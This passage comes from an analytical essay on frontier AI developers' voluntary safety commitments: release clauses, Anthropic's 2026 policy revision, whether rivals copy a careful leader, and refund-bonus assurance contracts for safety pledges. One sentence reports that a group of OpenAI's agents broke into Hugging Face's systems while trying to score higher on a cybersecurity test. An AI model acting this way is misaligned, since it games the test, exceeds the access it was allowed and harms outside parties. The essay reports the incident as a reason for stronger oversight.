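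Karnofsky replies that a promise nobody will keep is worse than an honest statement of what a company will do. He does not believe any frontier developer would slow down by much because of such a policy, so he thinks companies lose little by admitting it. A company that made the promise only to look good would drop it as soon as it had to act on it, and doing so would damage the credibility of safety policies in general. He thinks abandoning the promise at the last moment would encourage a race to the bottom much more than revising it in advance.

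The critics accept much of this. Mowshowitz thinks breaking a commitment openly now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, fear that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but they too prefer honesty to commitments a company will not follow.

The argument from honesty counts against promises that are too burdensome to keep, but not against a more modest promise that a developer could keep whatever its rivals did. Anthropic still makes such a promise about chemical and biological weapons.

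### The record of clauses invoked

None of the critics and defenders discussed here cites a case of a developer publicly invoking a release clause. Anthropic had apparently not used its footnote by February 2026, judging by the fact that Karnofsky was still discussing whether the company should have waited until it needed to. In April, Anthropic repeated that the collective action problem it feared had not yet arisen, and it kept that statement in July.

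There is less evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Using the clause would require a public announcement, so any use should be on the public record. But the critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn were responding to a clause that was one day old, and the later debate was mostly about Anthropic, so neither can show whether OpenAI has used the clause since.

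The downward spiral remains a prediction, with no known case. Developers can weaken a commitment more easily by revising it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each higher level of danger by the time it had built models at the level below, saying the promise would add unnecessary complexity. The article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* drew attention to the missing promise when Claude 4 Opus came out that spring. A later correction noted that the company's page of past versions did not highlight the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss it.

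In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards and narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the threats in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it.

Neither change depended on what a rival had done. The company didn't have to confirm anything about competitors or keep its safeguards stronger than theirs, as it would under OpenAI's clause. A release clause with conditions may therefore restrain a developer more than the ordinary amendment process does, but only if the developer uses the clause instead of simply amending its policy.

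### The dispute over broken promises

The angriest criticism of version 3.0 was that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He also cites an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

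Hubinger now says that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines and never claimed that they would not change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then a week later uses a sub-clause to change its privacy policy and shares them. He argues that the user would feel deceived, even though the policy's text allowed the change.

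The critics say that people relied on the promise and that some chose jobs because of it. Habryka recalls warning people who thought America had to beat China to powerful AI that China would steal the models. He says they dismissed the warning because Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose questions to the company Mowshowitz reprints, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation.

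Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions. He had expected large ones, because companies had never tried this kind of policy before. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and says he was one of the people at fault. But he disputes that the policy was meant to hold off regulation, since the people who wrote it hoped that governments would turn such commitments into law.

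These two admissions from inside the company leave little doubt that Anthropic gave that impression. The number of people who acted on it is harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly a few people's memories of private conversations.

The complaint is mostly that Anthropic did not state its condition clearly, which is not an objection to reciprocal commitments themselves. One commenter on Karnofsky's post notes that if Anthropic had meant to keep its policy only if other companies adopted equivalent ones, it could have written that into the policy. Mowshowitz agrees that a company whose commitment depends on others should say so. He read the old footnote about competitors as a provision for emergencies, not a general condition. He also thinks version 3.0 goes further, because it allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold unless it has a clear lead, while the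 footnote applied only if a rival had crossed one or was about to. A developer that used a release clause everyone had understood from the start would break no promise, but the clause could still lower everyone's safeguards.

### What the critics want instead

Hardly any of the critics want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. He would like the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks pausing because of the policy would have looked like self-sabotage. He puts more hope in regulation that acts directly on developers, such as legal liability for harm, limits on new data centres and taxes on chips.

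Mowshowitz wants firm commitments with concrete requirements. He would require the board, the chief executive, the safety officer and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, not just decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. He would also give some technical staff a veto.

The commenter aysja most misses a public statement that Anthropic would pause if everyone else did. That would also be a reciprocal commitment, but it would not release Anthropic from any existing safeguard if a rival was careless. Another commenter would like at least one company to stay committed to proving that its risks are low, which comes closest to an unconditional minimum. One commenter in the thread prefers conditional commitments to unilateral promises, but would allow only a negligible amount of added risk instead of letting a company weigh it against the benefits.

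An unconditional floor, a set of safeguards that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do, addresses much of the criticism of release clauses, although few critics explicitly propose one. It limits how far other developers can weaken their safeguards in response to a careless rival, and a developer's judgement about its rivals affects only the safeguards above the floor. Rivals also know which safeguards the developer will keep.

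The right level for the floor is hard to choose. Karnofsky's experience with goals that Anthropic could not reach suggests that developers will abandon a floor that is too high, while one that is too low protects very little. In the example, 60 works because A, B and C can all stay there while D is at 30. If they could sustain only 40, the average would be 37.5, not much better than with no floor. A company's board can also vote to change a floor that is part of a voluntary policy.

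## The case that one careful developer pulls its rivals up

A developer that keeps minimum safeguards whatever its rivals do may also lead those rivals to strengthen theirs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. In *Part 2* (November 2026), he added that he means setting an example and "using market-like forces" to spread it through the industry, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He argues that if this works, the total risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

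In a race to the top, a careful developer's example is supposed to reduce what its rivals gain by being careless, so no reciprocal commitment is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer always gains one point by weakening its safeguards. If doing so also makes it lose recruits, customers or reputation worth more than one point, it does better to keep its safeguards whatever the other developer does, and nobody has to enforce anything. But near the end of a race, that loss may not outweigh the gain, because a month's head start could be worth far more than a few good recruits.

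### How the example could spread

Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. The mechanism is plausible, since the leading developers compete for the same researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

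Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that it gives rivals an exaggerated picture of what recruits care about. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and a rival that hears the praise may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. Candidates can also respond only to practices they know about. A promise of thirty days of outside testing is easy to mention in an interview, while good protection against theft by employees may be invisible to outsiders.

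Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But customers can also push the other way, because strict safeguards make the product worse for some of them. In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one item on the list was the company's biological safeguards, which are so strict that biologists joke about them. Amodei said that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic.

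Published techniques can spread without any pressure from recruits or customers. If Anthropic publishes a better defence against jailbreaks, a rival can use it without paying for the research. The rival still has to pay to run it and may annoy some customers by wrongly refusing their requests, so cheap techniques should spread more easily than expensive ones.

Lawmakers can extend a practice to companies that would never have copied it. California now requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that Anthropic introduced voluntarily in 2023, and Amodei's list includes Anthropic's part in that law. His September essay called on governments to make other frontier developers match Anthropic's newest promise. OpenAI also argued in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

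A company that offers lawmakers a model for legislation can offer them a weak one. An AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the competing Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

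### Three cases in which rivals followed

Anthropic acted first in each of these cases, and at least one rival then did something similar.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Time between | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 3 and 8 months | Government summits; METR's work on the same idea |
| Stricter safeguards against biological misuse | 22 May 2025 | OpenAI, 17 July 2025 | 8 weeks | Similar test results at both companies |
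| Embedded evaluators | Pledge on 12 September 2026 | OpenAI: pledge the same day, agreements on 16 November | Hours for the pledge, 9 weeks for the agreements | A serious security incident; pressure for legislation; a White House accord |

The early frameworks are very similar, and they would probably have varied more if the companies had written them independently. But the companies could have arrived at similar frameworks without copying Anthropic, because METR had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to the whole industry.

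Governments were asking for such documents too. Before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to have one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, seventeen months after Anthropic. The deadline explains their timing much better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, since the governments in Seoul were asking for a kind of document that companies had already shown they could write.

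In the second case, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, without clear evidence that its new model needed them. Eight weeks later, OpenAI used similar reasoning when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it acted as a precaution.

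OpenAI would probably have added such safeguards in 2025 anyway. In February, three months before Anthropic acted, it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its own framework required safeguards once a model could do so. But Anthropic's decision may have affected the timing. When test results are ambiguous, a company can wait for clearer ones, and waiting looks worse after a competitor has acted on similar results.

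The third case is the best evidence of imitation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to Anthropic so they could check its safety practices from the inside. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both expressed support within hours. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI probably did not make the same promise, in the same words and on the same day, by coincidence.

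OpenAI delivered something more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The work is fairly substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

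Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention the pledge. Amodei says in his November essay that the accord advocated steps like Anthropic's across the industry. So Anthropic's example could have prompted OpenAI's pledge, and the government could have determined what OpenAI actually did. Apollo Research had also worked with OpenAI before, so part of the programme might have come about without Anthropic's example or the government's influence.

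Both companies were also responding to the same events. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei says he wants to slow down for two reasons, this incident and how quickly AI has begun to speed up its own development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside experts had been making this general point for years, so neither company needed to get the idea from the other.

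Anthropic was itself partly responding to pressure. Ough describes the pledge as a response to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could cause human extinction. He adds that voluntary inspections might keep legislators from intervening. In Amodei's account, the careful developer puts pressure on its rivals, but that week employees and politicians were putting pressure on all the developers.

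### Rivals that did not follow, and looser rules that spread

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, the same month in which OpenAI tightened its biological safeguards, and did not publish a report on its safety tests. By then such reports were normal practice at the other leading American developers, though not always a punctual one. xAI published a report in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised it in public. So the example alone did not persuade xAI, although public criticism from its rivals' employees may have.

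Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice for a developer than writing a report. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. OpenAI later delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government forced it to do so after officials found capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models, so the delay may not show that Anthropic's practice is spreading.

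Developers can also copy each other's exceptions. Anthropic had its release clause by March 2025, and OpenAI published its own in April. This order suggests copying as strongly as it does for the safety frameworks, but METR had recommended both measures to all developers in 2023, so they may have been following METR rather than each other. The release clauses are therefore as good evidence that a leading developer can pull its rivals down as the frameworks are of a race to the top.

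If Anthropic influences its rivals as much as Amodei believes, GovAI's researchers had reason to fear that other developers would use Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own safeguards. Recruits and journalists make a new safeguard attractive to rivals, but if they don't object when Anthropic gives one up, rivals may expect no objection to doing the same.

### Leading also speeds up the race

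Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but its presence at the front also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though he admits many mistakes.

Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers Anthropic's own standards far too low for superintelligence, so he thinks the safeguards the industry gains would not contain it and do not justify the faster progress towards it. He also points to Amodei's remark that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could get some of the safety benefit without leading the race towards superintelligence.

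An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without a careful leader, and the leader's example improves rivals' safeguards enough to cut this by a fifth, to 16%. If the leader's products also make everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by a quarter, the total returns to 20% and the leader has made no net difference. If the hurry raises the risk by more, the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody has measured either effect.

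Anthropic's speed is easier to estimate. METR's assessment of November 2026 put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times that rate, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. These estimates do not show how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, but they indicate that the company setting the example is moving unusually fast.

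Some critics think this discredits the example. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) supports a public statement objecting that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (posting as So8res) is unsure whether it is ever right to build a dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

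CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but partly supports Amodei's claim, counting in Anthropic's favour that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead. A lead that small leaves little time for safety work, and giving it up would also mean losing some of the influence that Amodei says comes with being in front.

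### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its two main purposes are to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

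Anthropic will also wait fourteen days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. He wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

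The fourteen-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI rapidly improves itself. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a fourteen-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

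Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down almost too small to discuss. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Anthropic proposes slowing to 85 km/h, while Häggström wants the car to stop.

If Lifland is right, the benefit of the delay depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic uses the six weeks and on whether other developers delay too. That makes the delay a good test of the race to the top. It is also a bigger sacrifice than most of the earlier examples. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

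Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an insider would expose such a trick. Anthropic could also afford a delay better than most companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that it had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest stock market listing on record.

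The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A single morning's share price is weak evidence, but a rival's board that expected investors to punish any slowdown now has one counterexample.

OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on the same day, but that is different from delaying a model of their own. Lotz's report of Anthropic's announcement mentions no rival that had taken either step. A few days would be too little time for a rival to do so anyway, since OpenAI took nine weeks to turn its pledge on evaluators into signed agreements.

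If a rival does delay its training, the reason may again be hard to identify. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training once, after the Hugging Face incident. The dates alone would suggest that Anthropic followed OpenAI. But employees across the industry were also asking for a slower pace. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Several companies could give in to their own employees at about the same time without imitating each other.

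A second company that adopted a wait of exactly fourteen days would be better evidence. There is no safety reason to choose fourteen days over ten or thirty, so the shared number would suggest copying, much as the shared phrase about access did in September. Internal documents could show whether a rival had planned its change before Anthropic's announcement, and whether its managers mentioned recruits, customers or the threat of a new law. Comparing American developers with Chinese ones would also help, because the Chinese developers see much of the same public evidence of danger but compete less with them for recruits. If only the American companies followed Anthropic, shared evidence alone could not explain it, though American politics still might.

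Researchers could also study what happens when the leader weakens its commitments. If rivals adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had it, some of them should drop it after Anthropic does, whereas rivals that adopted it because of the danger should keep it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is such a case. Researchers could use Zhu's method of comparing successive versions of each framework to check whether other developers have since loosened the same promises.

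## The case for pledges that bind only once enough developers have signed

Anthropic postponed its next training run without knowing whether any rival would do the same. It could instead have offered its rivals an assurance contract for a six-week delay, which would bind only once enough developers had signed. Unlike a release clause, such a contract would not lower any developer's existing safeguards.

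Economists and philosophers developed the theory of conditional pledges for public goods such as dikes and streetlights, which also benefit people who did not pay for them. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good too, because it also protects developers that did nothing to reduce the risk.

### From the assurance contract to the refund bonus

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to stop a flood. A resident who helps build it gets a payoff of 900 if the others also help, but loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays at home while the others build gets 950. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so everyone stays at home and the town floods.

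Residents may stay at home because they expect the others to stay away and don't want to waste their effort, or because they expect the others to build and want the benefit without the work, which economists call free riding. The mayor can remove the first reason by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. But a resident who expects enough others to come still prefers the 950 from staying at home to the 900 from helping.

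The philosopher David Schmidtz was an early advocate of contracts for such problems. In *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), he argued that they could raise much larger voluntary contributions than standard theory predicts, though he conceded that messy real cases may still need coercion. His wording is quoted in *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of his 1991 book. The contract binds a contributor only if the rest of the group promises enough to make the project worth more than that contributor's own payment. To stop free riding, Schmidtz suggests adding a clause that the project goes ahead only if everyone contributes, so that no one can hold out and still benefit.

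Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let contributors choose how much to give and refund the money if the total falls short. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. They could pay 0.5 each, but it is also stable for both to give nothing, because neither would pay the full cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that nobody offers as much as the light is worth to them, even by mistake. Each neighbour then knows that the other will offer less than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less can never secure the light. The neighbours then always fund a light that is worth more than it costs. The proof also requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption.

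Tabarrok was less confident that people would reach the good outcome. In a town of 25 where everyone must help, he counted more than 33 million stable combinations of choices, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. Once two residents refuse, no single person can get the dike built by changing their mind.

His remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser promises to pay signers a "refund bonus" if too few people sign. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a donor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to them. The donor gains $20 if the project goes ahead and the bonus if it doesn't. When every signature is necessary, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do.

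If the promise works, the organiser never pays. Tabarrok compares the promise to deposit insurance, which prevents the panic that would make it expensive. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) groups deposit insurance with Groupon deals, since both reduce the risk of joining in without punishing anyone who stays out.

### Six developers and one pledge

Suppose six developers are considering a pledge to give outside testers thirty days with each new model. The contract has four steps:

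1. An organiser publishes the pledge, a deadline, and the number of signatures it needs.
2. Each developer signs or refuses.
3. At the deadline, the organiser counts the signatures.
4. If there are enough, the signers must keep the pledge. If there are too few, the contract releases them, and in a dominant assurance contract the organiser also pays each signer.

In this invented example, keeping the pledge lowers each signer's payoff by 4. If enough developers sign, all six developers gain 10 from the lower risk, whether they signed or not. The table shows one developer's payoff when all six must sign.

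| | All five others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, no payment on failure | 6 | 0 |
| Sign, payment of 1 on failure | 6 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

A developer never gains by refusing, because its refusal leaves no pledge to benefit from. But without the payment, a developer that expects someone else to refuse also gains nothing by signing. Of the 64 possible combinations of choices, 58 are stable, and the pledge fails in 57 of those. In practice, signing also costs something, if only in lawyers' fees and management time, and even a small cost makes refusing the better choice for a developer that expects the pledge to fail. A payment of 1 makes signing better in both columns, provided that signing costs less than 1.

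The payment can also be too large. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, studied bonuses proportional to contributions and found that they work in theory as long as the total does not exceed the net value of the public good. A similar limit applies here, where the six developers gain 36 in total if the pledge succeeds. If the organiser promised each signer 8 on failure, five signers would collect 40, so the group could gain more by secretly agreeing that one developer would refuse to sign and sharing the money with it.

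Now suppose that five signatures are enough.

| | Fewer than four others sign | Exactly four others sign | All five others sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, payment of 1 on failure | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the other five have signed, the sixth gets 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining. Tabarrok proves more generally that when a contract needs fewer signatures than there are people, and no one randomises, the stable outcome is that exactly the required number sign. The town still gets its dike, so he does not count this as a failure. But the theory does not determine who signs, and every developer would like to be the one that stays out.

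If the six cannot settle this among themselves, each may leave its decision to chance. Suppose there is no payment on failure, and each developer signs with the same probability, chosen so that none could do better by changing its own. This probability is 30/34, or about 88%, and the pledge then fails about 15% of the time, although all six would have gained from it. A payment of 1 on failure reduces the failure rate only to about 14%.

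### Choosing the threshold

Requiring all six signatures removes free riding but gives the least willing developer a veto. Suppose one developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and values the pledge at 3 instead of 10. It refuses to sign because the pledge would leave it 1 worse off, and the other five each miss out on a gain of 6.

A developer that wants the pledge can also use its veto to bargain for concessions. Klosko (1992), reviewing Schmidtz's book, objects that a demand for unanimity gives anyone who refuses "enormous strategic leverage". In the example, the other five together gain 30 from the sixth signature, so the sixth could demand concessions worth almost that much before signing.

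Refund bonuses may weaken this kind of bargaining. Tabarrok's blog post *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) announces an experiment on the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs assets from several owners, such as adjoining plots of land, and any owner can hold out for more. Refund bonuses for owners who agreed to sell reduced the problem. This result may not apply to an AI developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, because it may not want the pledge at all, whereas a landowner who holds out usually wants a better price.

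Schmidtz calls people who truly do not want the good "honest holdouts", and would require unanimity only among everyone else. If the organiser knows that exactly one of the six developers is unwilling, it can ask for five signatures. Each willing developer then knows that the pledge fails without its signature, so none of them can free ride. The unwilling developer benefits without contributing, but it would not have signed anyway. Tabarrok reaches a similar result for an organiser that does not know how much each person values the good. It should set the threshold slightly above the number of signatures it expects, because each signature is then most likely to decide the outcome.

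The best threshold is therefore roughly the number of willing developers, which the organiser has to guess. If each of the six is willing with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all six are willing only 53% of the time, while at least five are willing 89% of the time. A threshold of five is much more likely to be met, but in the 53% of cases in which a threshold of six would have worked, it gives one developer an incentive to free ride.

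A willing developer may also pretend to be an honest holdout if the organiser is likely to make a second offer, as the review of Schmidtz's book points out. Suppose a contract that needs six signatures fails by one, and the organiser returns with a contract for the other five. The developer that refused now gets 10 without contributing. A developer that expects this has good reason to refuse the first contract, even if it wants the pledge.

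An organiser could prevent this by promising to make only one offer, but few developers would believe that promise. An organiser who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe is unlikely to give up after one failed contract.

The organiser could instead let each developer state its own threshold. Economists call this a conditional contribution mechanism. One developer might promise thirty days of testing if at least three developers, including itself, do the same, and another only if five do. The pledge then binds the largest group whose conditions all hold. If five developers state thresholds of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the sixth refuses, the pledge binds all five. If the two that asked for 5 had asked for 6, it would bind nobody, because only three developers would remain and two of them asked for 4. The organiser no longer has to guess the right threshold, but a developer that refuses while the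 other five sign still gets 10 without committing to the testing.

The content of the pledge matters too, because developers may prefer a weaker version. Bagnoli and Lipman illustrate the problem with two streetlights. The first costs 1 and is worth 1 to each of two neighbours. The second costs another 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each. If the neighbours split the cost of both lights, each pays 1.15 and gains 0.55. But if one neighbour pays only 0.15, there is still enough money for the first light, and that neighbour gains 0.85. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting the money in rounds, one light at a time. Similarly, a contract for exactly thirty days of testing, perhaps followed by another for sixty, should be harder to undercut than one that asks developers for as much testing as they can offer.

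All these examples assume that five careful developers make the world as safe as six would. If one careless developer can cause the catastrophe alone, a contract that leaves that developer out is worth far less than 10 to the others.

### Experiments with refund bonuses

In the first laboratory test, Cason and Zubrickas found that people responded to refund bonuses as the theory predicted, though with some systematic deviations. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a larger set of experiments with 280 Purdue University students.

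The students played in groups of ten. In each round, a group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100, but not what it was worth to the others. They could contribute as often as they liked and saw each contribution immediately, but they could not take money back. If the group reached 300, all ten received what the project was worth to them, including anyone who had given nothing. If not, everyone got a refund, and in some versions also a bonus of 20% of what they had contributed.

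| | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% bonus on all contributions | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% bonus on contributions in the first minute | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the two could be chance. The bonus limited to the first minute cost an average of 13 experimental dollars per project, compared with 21 for the other.

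Early contributions seem to matter because people watch each other. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered, and students who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. When the bonus covered the full two minutes, many students waited until the last seconds, and some projects failed because there was no time to coordinate. An organiser of a safety pledge might therefore offer a bonus only to the first few signers, especially since developers also watch what their rivals do.

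In Tabarrok's theory, a tiny payment is enough when everyone has to sign and everyone values the good equally. Neither condition held in this experiment, and the size of the bonus appeared to matter. With a 10% bonus for early contributions, groups funded 44 of 90 projects, or 49%. With several fixed bonuses, success rates were between 48% and 63%.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok introduces a longer summary of this research and says that refund bonuses "work!" In the 2021 experiments, the best version raised the success rate by about half, but it still failed a third of the time. Every project was well worth funding, since even the least valuable was worth 469 to the group and cost 300. The students earned only about $26 each. A frontier developer has far more at stake and more time to think, and it may believe that the pledge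 would harm it. The experiments are better evidence that a payment on failure changes people's willingness to go first than that any particular bonus would persuade an AI company.

### Who would pay developers if a pledge failed?

In crowdfunding, income from successful projects can pay for the bonuses on failed ones. Cason and colleagues calculate that an organiser with a target 10% above its costs would earn slightly more with the early bonus than without any bonus. A safety pledge produces no such income, because the time and revenue that signers give up do not go to the organiser, so someone else must fund the bonus.

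The bonuses could be large. Suppose thirty days of testing costs each developer $500 million in delayed revenue. A 20% bonus would then be $100 million per signer, and a pledge that got five signers but needed six would cost the funder $500 million. A government or charity would have to explain why it had paid AI companies that much for no additional safety. The developers could all pay into a common fund beforehand, but a developer that planned to refuse the pledge would also refuse to contribute.

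A developer could itself fund refund bonuses, which are payments to those who signed if the pledge fails to attract enough signatories. *Signaling Quality*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, shows that organisers with strong projects are more likely to offer these bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. If Anthropic offered to pay every rival that signed a failed pledge, the offer would suggest that Anthropic expected the others to sign.

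Good publicity might replace some of the money paid to signers when a pledge never takes effect, at no cost to the funder. A developer that signed such a pledge can still tell recruits and journalists that it was willing to hold back. However, this also rewards a developer that signs only because it is confident that a rival will refuse.

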